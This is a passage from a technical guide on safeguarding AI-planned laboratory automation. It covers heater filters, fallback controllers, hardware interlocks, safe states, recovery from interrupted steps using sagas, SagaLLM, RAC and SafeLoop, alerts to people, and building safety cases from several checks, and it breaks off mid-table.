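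A small program called a filter sits between the planner and the heater. It passes permitted commands unchanged and replaces any other command with the closest permitted one. At 60 °C, for example, it allows a request for 0.1 °C per second but reduces one for 0.4 to 0.2. The filter should record each change and report it to the planner, since slower heating can affect an experiment. Otherwise, the chemist might think the vial had spent longer at 60 °C than it had.

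The constant 0.02 determines how early the filter starts to slow the heating. With 0.1, the heater could stay at full power until 65 °C, which would save time but leave less room for error.

### A thermometer that is a minute late

The calculation assumes the filter has the current temperature. Suppose the thermometer's reading is always 60 seconds old, and the planner again requests full power, starting at 20 °C.

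| Time | True temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 50 s | 45 °C | 20 °C |
| 60 s | 50 °C | 20 °C |
| 110 s | 75 °C | 45 °C |

The filter should start to reduce the heating at 50 seconds, but the reading does not reach 45 °C until 110 seconds. By then the liquid is at 75 °C, and the filter still permits almost full power because it is correctly applying its formula to an old temperature. Ethanol boils at 78 °C, so it would start to boil about six seconds later.

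The best remedy is a faster thermometer in the liquid. Without one, the filter can estimate the current temperature from the thermometer reading and the heat the heater has recently supplied. At 50 seconds the reading is still 20 °C, but the heater has supplied enough energy to warm the liquid by 25 °C, so the filter correctly estimates 45 °C. This estimate would miss heat from an unexpected reaction until the thermometer registered it.

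The engineer can also make the filter stricter by lowering the constant from 0.02 to 0.006. The liquid then stays below 70 °C even with the 60-second lag. It takes about 167 seconds to reach 60 °C instead of 96, but this delay matters little for most solubility tests.

Infrequent updates cause a similar problem. If the filter recalculates only once a minute, it can permit heating at 0.5 °C per second when the liquid is at 45 °C, and the liquid can reach 75 °C before the next recalculation. *Safe-SDL* warns that the theory assumes continuous control, while laboratory software sends separate commands that take time to finish.

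### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee requires correct dynamics as well as the true state, meaning that the filter's model must correctly predict how the system responds to a command. Some errors in the model are harmless. If the vial holds 2.5 mL of ethanol instead of 5 mL, it warms twice as fast as the model predicts, but accurate and frequent temperature readings still let the filter slow the heating in time.

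Ignoring stored heat is a more serious error. In the filter's model, warming stops when the filter switches off the heater, but a real hotplate stays hot. With the heat transfer used earlier, 0.05 watts per degree, a plate at 120 °C would still warm liquid at 60 °C by 0.3 °C per second, above the permitted 0.2. For a hotplate, the model therefore has to include the plate's temperature.

The guarantee also requires enough control authority, meaning that in every state the system can reach, at least one available command must satisfy the condition. If the solid decomposes at 60 °C, the reaction alone warms the liquid by 0.2 °C per second. Above 60 °C the condition only permits slower warming, so switching off the heater is no longer enough and only active cooling could satisfy it.

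Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also drives a system back if noise or modelling errors push it outside the safe region. The theorem guarantees this return only if the equipment can carry out the commands the condition requires. At 72 °C, for example, h is −2, so the liquid would have to cool by at least 0.04 °C per second. With the heat loss assumed earlier, the vial cools by only about 0.026 °C per second when the heater is off.

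A laboratory usually has several limits, and each needs its own h. *Safe-SDL* requires the filter to satisfy all the limits at once. No filter can do this if the limits conflict, as the earlier rules about the arm and the hot plate do.

### A simple controller in reserve

While a filter corrects individual commands, the Simplex design replaces the whole controller when necessary. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them.

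For the vial, the complex controller could be an AI-written program that adjusts the heater to reach 60 °C quickly. The simple controller just switches the heater off. The decision module has to switch while this is still enough to keep the liquid below 70 °C. Suppose a different heater can warm the liquid by up to 4 °C more after it switches off. The module checks every 5 seconds, and in that time the liquid can warm by another 2.5 °C. The thermometer may also read 2 °C too low. The module must therefore switch at a reading of:

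70 − 4 − 2.5 − 2 = 61.5 °C

This is just enough to let the experiment run at 60 °C. If the module checked only every 10 seconds, it would have to switch at 59 °C, and the experiment could never reach its intended temperature. Better sensors and faster checks therefore let the complex controller do more.

The design needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. If that controller resumed as soon as the reading fell below 61.5 °C, the two controllers could alternate for hours. The laboratory could require the liquid to cool to 55 °C before switching back, and require a person to find the cause after a second switch.

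The Safe-ROS robot described earlier has a similar structure, with a stop command as its simple controller, but its safety program shares hardware with the software it supervises. *Safe-SDL* recommends running the final safety layer on dedicated hardware with verified firmware. In the Simplex design, the decision module and the simple controller would therefore run on separate hardware from the planner, ideally with their own thermometer.

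### Interlocks that software cannot override

A hardware interlock physically prevents an action or cuts the power when a condition fails. The hotplate's 65 °C cut-out is one example. The dosing device could also have a light beam across its chamber opening, with the door's motor powered only while the beam is unbroken. The door then could not close on the arm, whatever command the planner sent. Engineers should wire the circuit so that a broken cable or a failed lamp also stops the door.

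Interlocks are useful because they do not depend on the planner, the digital twin or the network, and because they are fast. *Safe-SDL* discusses a method of making materials that heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for any person to intervene. It recommends limiting the total energy available, so that even a failed control system cannot release too much. For high-pressure vessels, it recommends relief valves and rupture disks, which open under pressure without a computer.

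The same approach can help with the decomposing solid. If the vial sits tightly in a 50 g aluminium block, the block adds about 45 joules per degree of heat capacity to the ethanol's 10. The reaction's 150 joules would then warm the vial and block by about 3 °C instead of 15 °C, if the heat spreads evenly. This protection works without a sensor or a decision, but it slows heating because the heater must also warm the block.

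The laboratory has to test an interlock regularly, because a cut-out with a stuck contact looks normal until it is needed. One test is to heat the empty plate until the power cuts out. Safety engineers give interlocks and similar safety functions reliability ratings. An interlock also does not account for the wider situation, so a switch that cuts all power to protect the arm could stop a cooling pump.

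### When stopping is dangerous

Many of these safeguards work by stopping equipment, but stopped equipment is not always in a safe state, meaning one in which it can be left without causing harm. An arm that stops while holding an open vial of ethanol lets flammable vapour escape into the room. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power drops the vial. A mobile robot that stops in a doorway can block the way to an injured person, so Chemist Eye is designed to move robots as well as stop them.

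Reactions that need cooling are even more dangerous. Suppose a reaction in 200 g of solvent produces 20 watts of heat, which a cooling pump removes. If the solvent needs 2 joules to warm 1 g by 1 °C, the mixture will warm by 3 °C per minute once the pump stops. If its normal temperature is 20 °C below its limit, it will reach that limit in less than 7 minutes. The real time is shorter, because most reactions speed up as they warm.

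The right response is to stop adding reagents but keep the cooling and stirring on. Stopping the stirrer can let unreacted material collect in one place, and it may react all at once when stirring resumes. An emergency stop for this reaction therefore needs separate circuits for the feed pump, the cooling and the stirrer, and the cooling needs backup power.

Engineers can choose a safe state by asking what would happen if every motor, pump and heater stopped at the worst moment of the step and nobody came for an hour. The answers show what must switch off, what must stay on, and whether the arm should move first. The table applies this method to the solubility test.

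| Interrupted step | Danger if everything stops | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the vial in the dosing device | Very little, since the vial is empty | The arm holds still |
| 2. Dose the solid | Powder keeps falling through an open outlet | Outlet shut, door closed |
| 3. Retrieve the vial | The gripper opens and drops the vial | A spring keeps the gripper closed, and the arm lowers the vial into a rack if it can |
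| 4. Add the ethanol | Vapour escapes from the open vial | Pump off, heater locked off, fume extraction on |
| 5. Fit the vented cap | A loose cap looks as if it fits | Heater locked off, fume extraction on |
| 6. Heat the vial | The hot plate continues to warm the liquid | Heater off, plate lowered away from the vial, arm clear, fume extraction on |

How the arm should stop also depends on the reason for stopping. If a thermometer fails while the arm is carrying a vial, the arm can finish the short movement to the rack. If a person's hand is in the way, the arm has to stop at once, even if the vial is open. When several hazards occur together, the system needs an order of priority. Chemist Eye puts fire first, then a possible medical emergency, then a missing lab coat.

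A safe state may also last only a limited time. If a battery can run the reaction's cooling pump for 30 minutes, the alarm has to reach someone who can arrive before then. Moving to the safe state can fail as well, so each movement needs a fallback. If the arm cannot reach the rack, for example, it can hold the vial still while the fume extraction keeps running.

Engineers should choose these states before the run and store them outside the planner's control, because a language model that takes several seconds to respond is too slow to choose one during an emergency. They can test their choices in the trial with water and a harmless powder by pressing the stop button in the middle of each step, cutting the power in a second trial, and checking where the vial, the liquid and the arm end up.

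## Recovering from a half-finished run

A safe state keeps people and equipment out of danger, but it does not finish the experiment. After a stop, the arm may be holding a vial, the pump may have delivered part of its volume, and the software's record may match neither. Recovery has five stages:

1. Bring the equipment to the safe state that the engineers chose before the run.
2. Find out what happened by measuring the equipment and the materials.
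3. Decide how to continue.
4. Carry out the decision, with the same checks as for any new plan.
5. Confirm the result with a new measurement and correct the record.

The equipment should stay locked against other programs until the last stage is complete. Otherwise, another job could move the vial while people are still working out what is in it.

An error message usually identifies the command that failed, but not how much of the action had already taken place. The measurements are therefore still needed, though they are easy to skip when the message seems to explain what went wrong.

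### A lost connection to the pump

Suppose the software tells the pump to add 5 mL of ethanol in the solubility test, and the connection fails before the pump's reply arrives. The table shows what happens in three cases if the software sends the command again.

| What happened | Log of commands sent | Ethanol in the vial | Weight gain | After a blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command never reached the pump | "Add 5 mL", no reply | 0 mL | 0 g | 5 mL |
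| The pump stopped partway | "Add 5 mL", no reply | 2 mL | 1.58 g | 7 mL |
| The pump finished, but its reply got lost | "Add 5 mL", no reply | 5 mL | 3.95 g | 10 mL |

The log doesn't show which case occurred, because its entry is the same in all three. In the last case, a retry leaves 100 mg of solid in 10 mL, or 10 mg per millilitre instead of 20. If the solid then dissolves, the chemist will conclude that its solubility is twice what the test showed.

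A balance can distinguish the cases. Ethanol weighs 0.789 g per millilitre at 20 °C, so if the vial has gained 1.58 g since the end of dosing, the amount of ethanol in it is:

1.58 g ÷ 0.789 g/mL = 2.0 mL

The pump therefore has 3 mL left to add. After that, the total gain should be 3.95 g, which another weighing can confirm.

The method requires the vial's weight from before the step. Without it, the software would have to assume a typical weight for an empty vial, and if vials varied by 0.2 g, the estimate could be off by 0.25 mL. Two readings a few seconds apart are better than one, because a rising weight means the pump is still running.

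The pump's controller may have kept the old command and may finish it when the connection returns. If the software had already ordered the missing 3 mL, the vial would end up with 8 mL. The software should cancel the old command and check that the pump has accepted the cancellation before sending a new command.

The balance reading can still be used to finish the run after some liquid has evaporated. If the pump delivered 2.2 mL and 0.2 mL has since evaporated, the balance shows the 2 mL that remain. Reaching 20 mg per millilitre depends on this remaining volume, although it is the wrong figure for diagnosing the pump.

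### Commands that are safe to repeat

"Set the hotplate to 60 °C" has the same effect whether the software sends it once or five times. Computer scientists call such commands idempotent. "Add 5 mL of ethanol" is not idempotent, but an engineer can replace it with "add ethanol until the weight gain is 3.95 g". As long as the balance works, repeating this command after an interruption at 2 mL adds the remaining 3 mL, and repeating it after a completed step adds nothing.

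The device can also keep track of what it has done. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray proposed that a device acting in the real world should record each action and ignore any command to repeat it. For example, the software could number its commands, so that if it sent command 4017 twice, the pump would add 5 mL only once.

This prevents the 10 mL result but not the 7 mL one. If the pump loses power after 2 mL, it has no record of a finished command, so it will run the repeated command in full. To prevent this, the pump has to save its progress while it works or measure it afterwards from its plunger's position.

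The numbering also fails if the planner writes the command again. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites research showing that re-running an AI agent from a restored state is unsafe, because the agent produces a slightly different request the second time. If the planner orders "5.0 mL of ethanol" as command 4018, the pump will treat it as new work. The software should therefore resend the stored command under its old number without running the planner again.

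### When no measurement can settle it

If the laboratory cannot measure the amount, for instance because the vessel is bolted into a reactor, the record should give a range, here 0 to 5 mL, rather than a guess. Restoring the earlier record, as UniLabOS does, would enter 0 mL, a guess that can lead to a double dose.

If the laboratory knows the range a volume falls in, it can look for an action that is acceptable at both ends. Suppose a 10 mL vial contains between 0 and 5 mL of solvent, and the laboratory adds another 5 mL. The total is now between 5 and 10 mL. If some of the solid stays undissolved, it would not have dissolved completely in 5 mL either, so the chemist has a valid negative result. If all of it dissolves, the test is inconclusive, and the chemist has to repeat it.

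This approach can't be used if one end of the range is dangerous. If a reagent reacts violently in excess, nobody should add more on the chance that the first portion never arrived. The remaining options are to discard the sample or ask a person to inspect it. Whoever discards it should assume the most hazardous contents in the range, which for this vial means treating it as flammable waste.

### Five ways to continue

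Once the laboratory has established the state, or the range of possible states, it has five choices.

| Choice | What it means | When it is suitable | In the ethanol step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeat the whole command | Nothing happened the first time, or the command is idempotent | The weight has not changed, so order 5 mL |
| Resume | Do only the part that is missing | The laboratory has measured the progress, and the material has not changed during the stop | The vial holds 2 mL, so order 3 mL |
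| Reverse | Restore the earlier state | Some available action restores everything that matters | Not possible, because drawing off the ethanol would also remove dissolved solid |
| Compensate | Offset the effect with a new action | The result still serves the purpose of the experiment | The vial holds slightly too much, so let the excess evaporate at room temperature |
| Discard | Dispose of the sample and start again | There is enough material for a new start and a safe route for the waste | The volume is unknown and no useful result is possible |

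The right response to a fault can depend on how long ago it happened. After ten minutes, resuming with 3 mL is reasonable. After a night in 2 mL at 50 mg per millilitre, some of the solid may have dissolved and recrystallised in another form, a problem VERID did not have with dyed water.

The cause of the fault also matters, because retrying will not repair a broken gripper. If a working gripper slips on one attempt in ten, it should slip three times in a row only once in a thousand times, so a third failure in a row is good evidence that something has broken. A fixed limit on retries stops the robot from repeating a failing motion indefinitely and wearing out the vial or the rack.

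Whichever choice the laboratory makes, the remaining steps have to pass the earlier checks again, because they now start from a different state.

### Sagas

When a failure affects several completed steps, the software needs a rule for which ones to undo and in what order. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed one for databases, where a long-running transaction holds on to resources and delays shorter transactions. The paper suggested splitting the long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

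Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pair each with a compensation C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

For example, if the software books a flight and then a hotel, but fails to book a train, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. A robot arm that has put a vial into a device and shut the door has to open the door before it can take the vial out.

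The sequence contains no compensation for Tⱼ itself. A database does not need one because each small transaction is atomic, so a failed transaction has no lasting effect on the data. But a failed laboratory step may have done half its work, and that half-finished work is often the most urgent problem.

Suppose the pump in the solubility test fails in step 4 after dispensing 2 mL, and the software begins to compensate for steps 3, 2 and 1. Step 3 took the vial out of the dosing device, so its compensation puts the vial back. That compensation was written for a vial of dry powder, but the vial now contains ethanol, which must not go into the dosing device. The software therefore has to deal with the failed step first, and check the preconditions of every compensation against the measured state.

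Letting other work run in between creates another problem. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that if a second transaction has already read a value that the first one wrote, undoing the first is not enough. The database must also abort the second, and perhaps others that relied on it, a chain known as cascading aborts. Laboratories have the same problem with stock solutions. If a robot has filled 20 vials from a bottle before anyone notices that the solution's concentration is wrong, correcting the bottle does not fix the vials. The laboratory can find them only if its records show which samples came from which bottle.

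### What compensation costs in a laboratory

In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal as a real action, one that software can compensate for but not undo. The software might compensate by having the hole welded shut or a new piece fetched. Both are physical actions with their own costs and risks.

Compensation can use up stock. Discarding the vial and starting again takes another 100 mg of solid and another 5 mL of ethanol. A laboratory that begins with 250 mg of solid has enough for the first attempt and one fresh start. If the software allows three fresh starts, it will run short of solid on the second, so it has to check the remaining stock before deciding to start again.

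A remedy can also create a hazard. Suppose a pump has delivered 10 mL of a strong acid by mistake, at 5 moles per litre, and the plan is to neutralise it with an equal volume of strong base at the same concentration. The reaction releases about 57 kilojoules per mole, or roughly 2,850 joules for this amount. The 20 mL of mixture needs about 84 joules to warm by 1 °C, so adding the base all at once would heat it by about 34 °C. If a flammable solvent were present, that heating could be more dangerous than the original mistake.

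Compensating actions can also fail. If each succeeds 95% of the time, a sequence of five succeeds only 77% of the time. The actual rate may be lower, because whatever stopped the run may also stop the recovery. If the software loses its connection to the pump, it can neither confirm the first dose nor make the pump dispense the missing ethanol. Plan writers should specify a fallback for each compensating action that needs as little working equipment as possible, such as leaving the vial under the fume extraction until someone comes.

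### Sagas for AI agents

SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng developed at Stanford University, applies sagas to groups of language-model agents and uses separate agents to check the plans. For each operation, it records the data involved, the inputs and outputs, the agent's reasoning, and which other operations depend on it. After a failure, it follows these dependencies to find the steps that need compensation.

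The tests were planning puzzles. In one, a family must arrange airport pickups and cooking for a 6 pm Thanksgiving dinner, but one flight is three hours late. The language model Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM instead stores the rules and each person's situation outside the conversation, returns everyone to the last saved state, and plans again from there.

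Returning everyone in a schedule to a saved state means changing some text. Chang and Geng say that a failed saga returns to the original state, but even their travel example doesn't fully do so, because cancelling the flight costs a fee. In another of their puzzles, the model DeepSeek R1 wrongly rewrote a traveller's position after a traffic alert. In a laboratory, a planner that can edit the record of what has happened could wrongly change a vial's position in the same way, so it should have read-only access to the measured state.

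*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, May 2026) leaves less of the recovery to the language model. Ordinary code logs each call to a software tool before and after it runs. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error seems temporary, waiting between attempts. If the call still fails, a language model looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and gives the agent a summary of what happened.

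Developers can specify which tool undoes another in RAC's settings or in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to identify the undo tool. If it finds none, RAC treats the original tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. They defend it with the example of printing, which has no undo tool, and argue that raising an error for every such tool would block ordinary work.

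In a laboratory, the assumption would be dangerous. Heating an untested solid can't be undone, so RAC would treat the step that did the most damage as one that changed nothing. A laboratory version has to assume instead that an action without a known compensation is irreversible. It would also need to change the order in which it tries recovery methods. Software usually classes a lost connection as a temporary error, so it would first respond to the pump's missing reply by retrying the command without checking whether the pump had run. RAC's log has entries for pending, failed, completed and compensated calls, but none for partially completed calls.

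If a compensation fails, the published algorithm reports the error to the user and stops, leaving the earlier steps uncompensated. RAC also rolls back everything instead of only the affected part. In the solubility test, it would discard a correct 100 mg dose because of a fault in the ethanol pump.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service and on planning problems, running each planning problem three times. In the hardest one, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no stray bookings in two of the three runs and SagaLLM in one, while agents without either system always failed. With the more capable GPT-5.4, no system succeeded in any run. The ranking is uncertain with so few runs, but a better language model did not solve the problem.

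SagaLLM's recovery also ran out of control in an extra test without the usual limits, going through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. The team had repaired SagaLLM's published code to make it run, so some of this behaviour may come from the repairs. The result in software was a large computing bill, but on a robot each compensation would have been a physical motion, perhaps with real material. Neither SagaLLM nor RAC has evidence from physical equipment, and any laboratory that adopts their methods should set a hard limit on the number of recovery actions.

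### SafeLoop

A robot arm is one of the few parts of a laboratory that can return almost exactly to an earlier state, provided nothing is in the way. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses this to move an arm away from trouble before it happens. A vision-language-action model generates the arm's motions, and SafeLoop leaves that model unchanged.

SafeLoop adds two programs. One is a risk predictor, which uses the last three camera images, the arm's joint readings and the proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur. It makes separate estimates for the robot's body and for objects. Body hazards are collisions, a stuck arm and uncontrolled motion. Object hazards include dropping something or knocking over something that is not part of the task.

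About once a second, another program, the decider, uses these estimates to choose whether to continue the run, save the current joint positions as a checkpoint, or roll back. For a rollback, the software picks the saved position with the lowest predicted risk, skipping very recent ones, and plans a collision-free path to it. If it finds no such position or path, it cancels the rollback. A saved position is "safe" only in the sense that its predicted risk was below a threshold when the software saved it.

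After the rollback, the original model takes over again. It chooses its motions partly at random, so it may take a different route the second time. If it makes the same mistake, SafeLoop could keep rolling back and retrying indefinitely, so the software enforces a waiting time between rollbacks and limits their number.

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on 24 simulated household tasks with 16 random seeds each, or 384 runs per method. With the OpenVLA-OFT model, SafeLoop reduced the share of runs with a body hazard from 22.9% to 5.7%. Task success barely changed, rising from 67.7% to 68.2%. This is expected, because moving the arm back does not make the model better at the task.

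To test whether the rollback itself helped, the team used another model, PI-0, and replaced the rollback with a new action chosen from the arm's current position. They also tried rollback with fixed risk thresholds instead of the trained decider.

| Version | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard | Hazard events per 1,000 steps | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20.8% | 30.2% | 1.21 | 59.4% |
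| New action, no rollback | 16.6% | 13.5% | 0.53 | 60.4% |
| Rollback with fixed thresholds | 7.3% | 8.9% | 0.25 | 58.3% |
| SafeLoop | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.22 | 59.6% |

Choosing a new action achieved about 70% of SafeLoop's reduction in object hazards but only about a quarter of its reduction in body hazards. Lou and colleagues explain that an arm wedged against something often cannot free itself with a different next move, but rollback pulls it out. The fixed thresholds performed nearly as well as the trained decider, which is encouraging for laboratories because people can read and test a threshold more easily than a neural network. A version that stopped whenever it predicted a hazard almost never completed a task.

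An earlier method called SAFE, combined with backtracking, did slightly better on body hazards (4.4%) but worse on object hazards (9.9%). Its warnings about objects often came only after the robot had dropped them.

The simulated results may be a little too favourable. When the simulated arm could not move back normally, the software could restore a saved state directly, which has no equivalent on a real robot. Lou and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

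SafeLoop was also tested on a real two-armed robot, which folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. The risk predictor was retrained with labelled images from the real robot, but the decider was kept from the simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and task success stayed at its earlier level. These objects tolerate mistakes well, and 25 runs are too few to detect rare accidents.

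Lou and colleagues state that rollback restores only the robot's position and that irreversible changes to objects remain. If the arm knocks over a cup, the arm can return to its earlier position, but the cup will still be on its side. In the solubility test, the arm could back away from a spill and leave the ethanol on the bench. The planner then needs new observations of the bench, because the checkpoint describes only the arm.

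Rollback can cause damage if the arm has picked something up since the checkpoint. If the checkpoint was saved with the gripper open and the arm now holds a vial, restoring the gripper's position would drop the vial. Even if the gripper stays closed, the path back has to allow for the vial's length, as the RABIT trials showed. If the vial is open, the arm also has to keep it upright and move slowly. For a laboratory arm, the software should save what the gripper holds along with the joint positions, and reject any checkpoint that does not match what the gripper currently holds.

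### Calling a person

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and bake powders overnight to make new materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a run halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that the robots cannot always reset themselves. A graduate student, who is probably asleep, gets an e-mail and a Slack alert. The student can then log in remotely, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem.

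A person who has just woken up needs a short account of the situation. Bhatia and Neuman point out that current AI systems mostly produce detailed logs for investigators who will read them months later. They propose a summary with four parts: what the system completed, what it undid, what is still pending and what is irreversible. For the interrupted ethanol step, it could look like this:

- Completed: the device dosed 100 mg of solid, and the pump added 2 mL of ethanol, according to a weighing at 00:42.
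- Undone: nothing.
- Pending: 3 mL of ethanol, the cap and the heating.
- Irreversible: nothing so far, but the open vial is losing about 0.05 g of ethanol an hour.

The message should also contain the decision the person has to make, a current camera image, and what the system will do if nobody answers. Bhatia and Neuman note that the person may be asleep or offline, but leave open how a system should handle this. A laboratory can partly address the problem by choosing a default before the run. For instance, if nobody replies within an hour, the arm could fit the vented cap to slow the evaporation, then wait. A fault that becomes dangerous within minutes needs an automatic response.

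A late reply can be wrong even if it would have been right when the alert went out. Suppose nobody capped the vial and the student answers after seven hours. The vial has lost 0.35 g of ethanol and now holds about 1.56 mL. If the student approves the 3 mL in the message, the total will be 4.56 mL and the concentration about 22 mg per millilitre. It is better to ask the student to approve the target, a total weight gain of 3.95 g, and let the software calculate the volume to add from a new reading.

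Stopping a run can itself cause a loss that a person might have preferred to avoid. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an AI agent that pays a non-refundable deposit on an apartment, after which the letting agency's software requests far too much personal data. A security monitor correctly ends the application, but the customer loses the deposit without being asked. Bhatia and Neuman argue that when a halt would cause an irreversible loss, the system should first let the person choose which loss to accept. In a laboratory, this could apply when a sample will spoil within 20 minutes and the only fault is a broken camera, because a person nearby could look at the vial and let the run continue. The system should not wait for an answer when waiting would put someone in danger.

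Remote repairs need the same checks as the planner's commands, since a tired operator can also drive the arm into a closed door. If someone has to reach into the equipment, a physical switch should cut power to the arm first. Before the software regains control, the person should step back and the software should take new readings, because the person may have moved things and left its record out of date.

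Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that developers may weaken the checks that prevent failures if recovery is easy, though they note that nobody has measured this effect in such systems. They propose counting every rollback permanently against the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses. A laboratory can do this by logging each recovery with its cause. The ethanol pump needs repair if it causes recoveries in 40 runs a month, even if every experiment finishes on time.

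## Judging whether the whole system is safe enough

Each stage of the procedure produces its own evidence, such as a proof, a passed simulation, a signed approval or a log of recoveries. An auditor has to combine this evidence to support one claim about the whole system, for example that the solubility test will not start a fire. Safety engineers call the written argument for such a claim a safety case.

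### One claim from several guarantees

Every guarantee in the procedure depends on assumptions, so the auditor has to find out which other stage ensures that each assumption holds. For example, the procedure guarantees that the arm never hits the dosing device's door. Model checking proves that the arm enters only when the software has recorded the door as open, but this prevents a collision only if the record is right. A sensor checks the door just before the move, and someone tests the sensor each month by shutting the door by hand.

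| Stage | What a pass shows | What it assumes | What would expose a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | The rules cover the hazards that people thought of | Nobody missed a hazard | A near miss that broke no rule |
| Formal verification | The plan breaks no rule in the model | The model matches the equipment | Sending each device a command and comparing its response with the model |
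| Simulation | The plan works in the simulator | The starting state, parameters and physics are right | Replaying old runs, including failed ones |
| Trial on stand-ins | The motions and amounts work with harmless materials | The real materials behave similarly | A small run with the real materials |
| Approval | A person accepted the plan | The reviewer had the right facts and read them | A planted faulty plan |
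| Runtime monitoring | The readings stayed within tolerance | The sensors are accurate and fast enough | A second sensor of a different type |
| Recovery | The system reached a known state after a fault | The equipment needed for recovery still works | Interrupting a practice run at its worst moment |

Two stages can also provide circular evidence for each other. Suppose the simulator predicts that the gripper will hold a vial, the software copies this prediction into the digital twin, and the monitor compares the twin with the prediction. The twin and the prediction will agree even if the gripper is empty. Each chain of assumptions therefore has to end in a physical measurement or test.

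The system may depend on assumptions that none of its stages guarantee, such as the assumption that the bottle in the rack contains ethanol. The laboratory can add a barcode scan or limit its safety claim to runs in which a person has confirmed the bottle's contents.

### Three checks and one wrong map

Suppose a symbolic check, a collision simulator and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

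0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But all three may work from the same map of the equipment. Suppose that in 2% of dangerous plans the map is wrong in a way that defeats every check, and that the checks miss 10% of the others independently. The share that gets through is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

This is 21 times as many as before. A fourth check that uses the same map would reduce the figure only to about 2.0%. Halving the number of map errors would reduce it to 1.1%, so the laboratory would gain more from measuring its equipment again than from adding the check.

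Checks can also fail together even when no single part is at fault, because some plans are hard for all of them to judge. Suppose 90% of dangerous plans are obvious and 10% are subtle. Each check misses 2% of the obvious ones and 82% of the subtle ones, so each misses 10% overall. About 5.5% of dangerous plans then get past all three checks, and nearly all of those are subtle.

Software engineers have known since the 1980s that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

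Having one language model check a plan repeatedly has similar limits. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tested planners on simulated household chores with safety conditions. On the harder set of tasks, a GPT-4.1-Mini planner completed 30% safely without a critic and 38% after one round of criticism from the larger GPT-4.1. A second round left the figure at 38%, and a third raised it to 39%. The later rounds helped slightly more on an easier set, where they raised the safe completion rate from 74% to 78%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to how the planner acted on the criticism rather than to the criticism itself.

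### Looking for shared causes

To find shared causes of failure, the auditor lists what each check depends on, including its data, sensors, power supply, network, software and authors. Anything listed under two checks could make both fail.

The symbolic check, the simulator and the reviewer's screen in the solubility test may all get their information about the vial's contents from the digital twin. A balance doesn't use the twin, so it can catch an error that the other three share. If one language model writes the plan, reviews it and sets the expected results, a gap in its knowledge of chemistry affects all three steps.

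Checks can also fail together when the written limits omit a hazard. *LabSafety Bench* (2024), a set of test questions on laboratory hazards, cites a 2023 accident in Visakhapatnam, India, in which static electricity made an ethanol pipeline explode. The rules for the solubility test cover boiling, pressure and collisions, but not static electricity, so no check that relies on them would flag pumping ethanol through an ungrounded tube.

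### Planting faults

A laboratory can test its safeguards by causing faults on purpose, as the RABIT team did with 16 bugs. The table gives four such tests for the solubility equipment, using water and empty or harmless vials. The hardware cut-outs stay connected throughout.

| Planted fault | How to plant it | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labware | Swap the vial rack for a soft foam copy that is 5 mm taller | The system notices the new height and refuses to start | The arm descends to the old height |
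| Stuck sensor | Make the software repeat a reading of 40 °C while the hotplate warms water | The monitor notices that the reading never changes and switches off the heater | The controller keeps adding heat |
| Lost connection | Unplug the pump's network cable while it delivers water | The system weighs the vial before it sends another command | The system orders the full 5 mL again |
| Failed compensation | Stop the pump partway and remove the cap that the recovery plan needs | The system uses its fallback and calls a person | The system logs the recovery as complete |

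The last test needs two faults at once, because a compensation starts only after something else has gone wrong. Such combinations are rare in ordinary runs, so without this test a laboratory may first learn about them in an accident.

If the first check refuses a planted plan, the laboratory should still give the plan to the other checks, to learn whether they would have caught it. Suppose two checks each miss 20 of 200 planted dangerous plans. If their errors were independent, both checks would miss about 2 of the same plans. If they both miss the same 12, their errors are correlated, and the auditor can look for a feature those 12 plans share.

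By the 3/n rule, a laboratory needs to plant about 3,000 dangerous plans and catch every one to support a claim that at most 0.1% get through. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Planted faults are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving a low failure rate. The laboratory should repeat the tests after any change that could affect the result, including an update to the planner's language model.

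### Which rates to record

A count of violations is not very informative by itself, because a robot that never moves breaks no rules. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reports four rates together. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs reach their goal, and that 30 of those 80 break a safety condition, as do 5 of the 20 that fail.

| Rate | What it counts | In this example |
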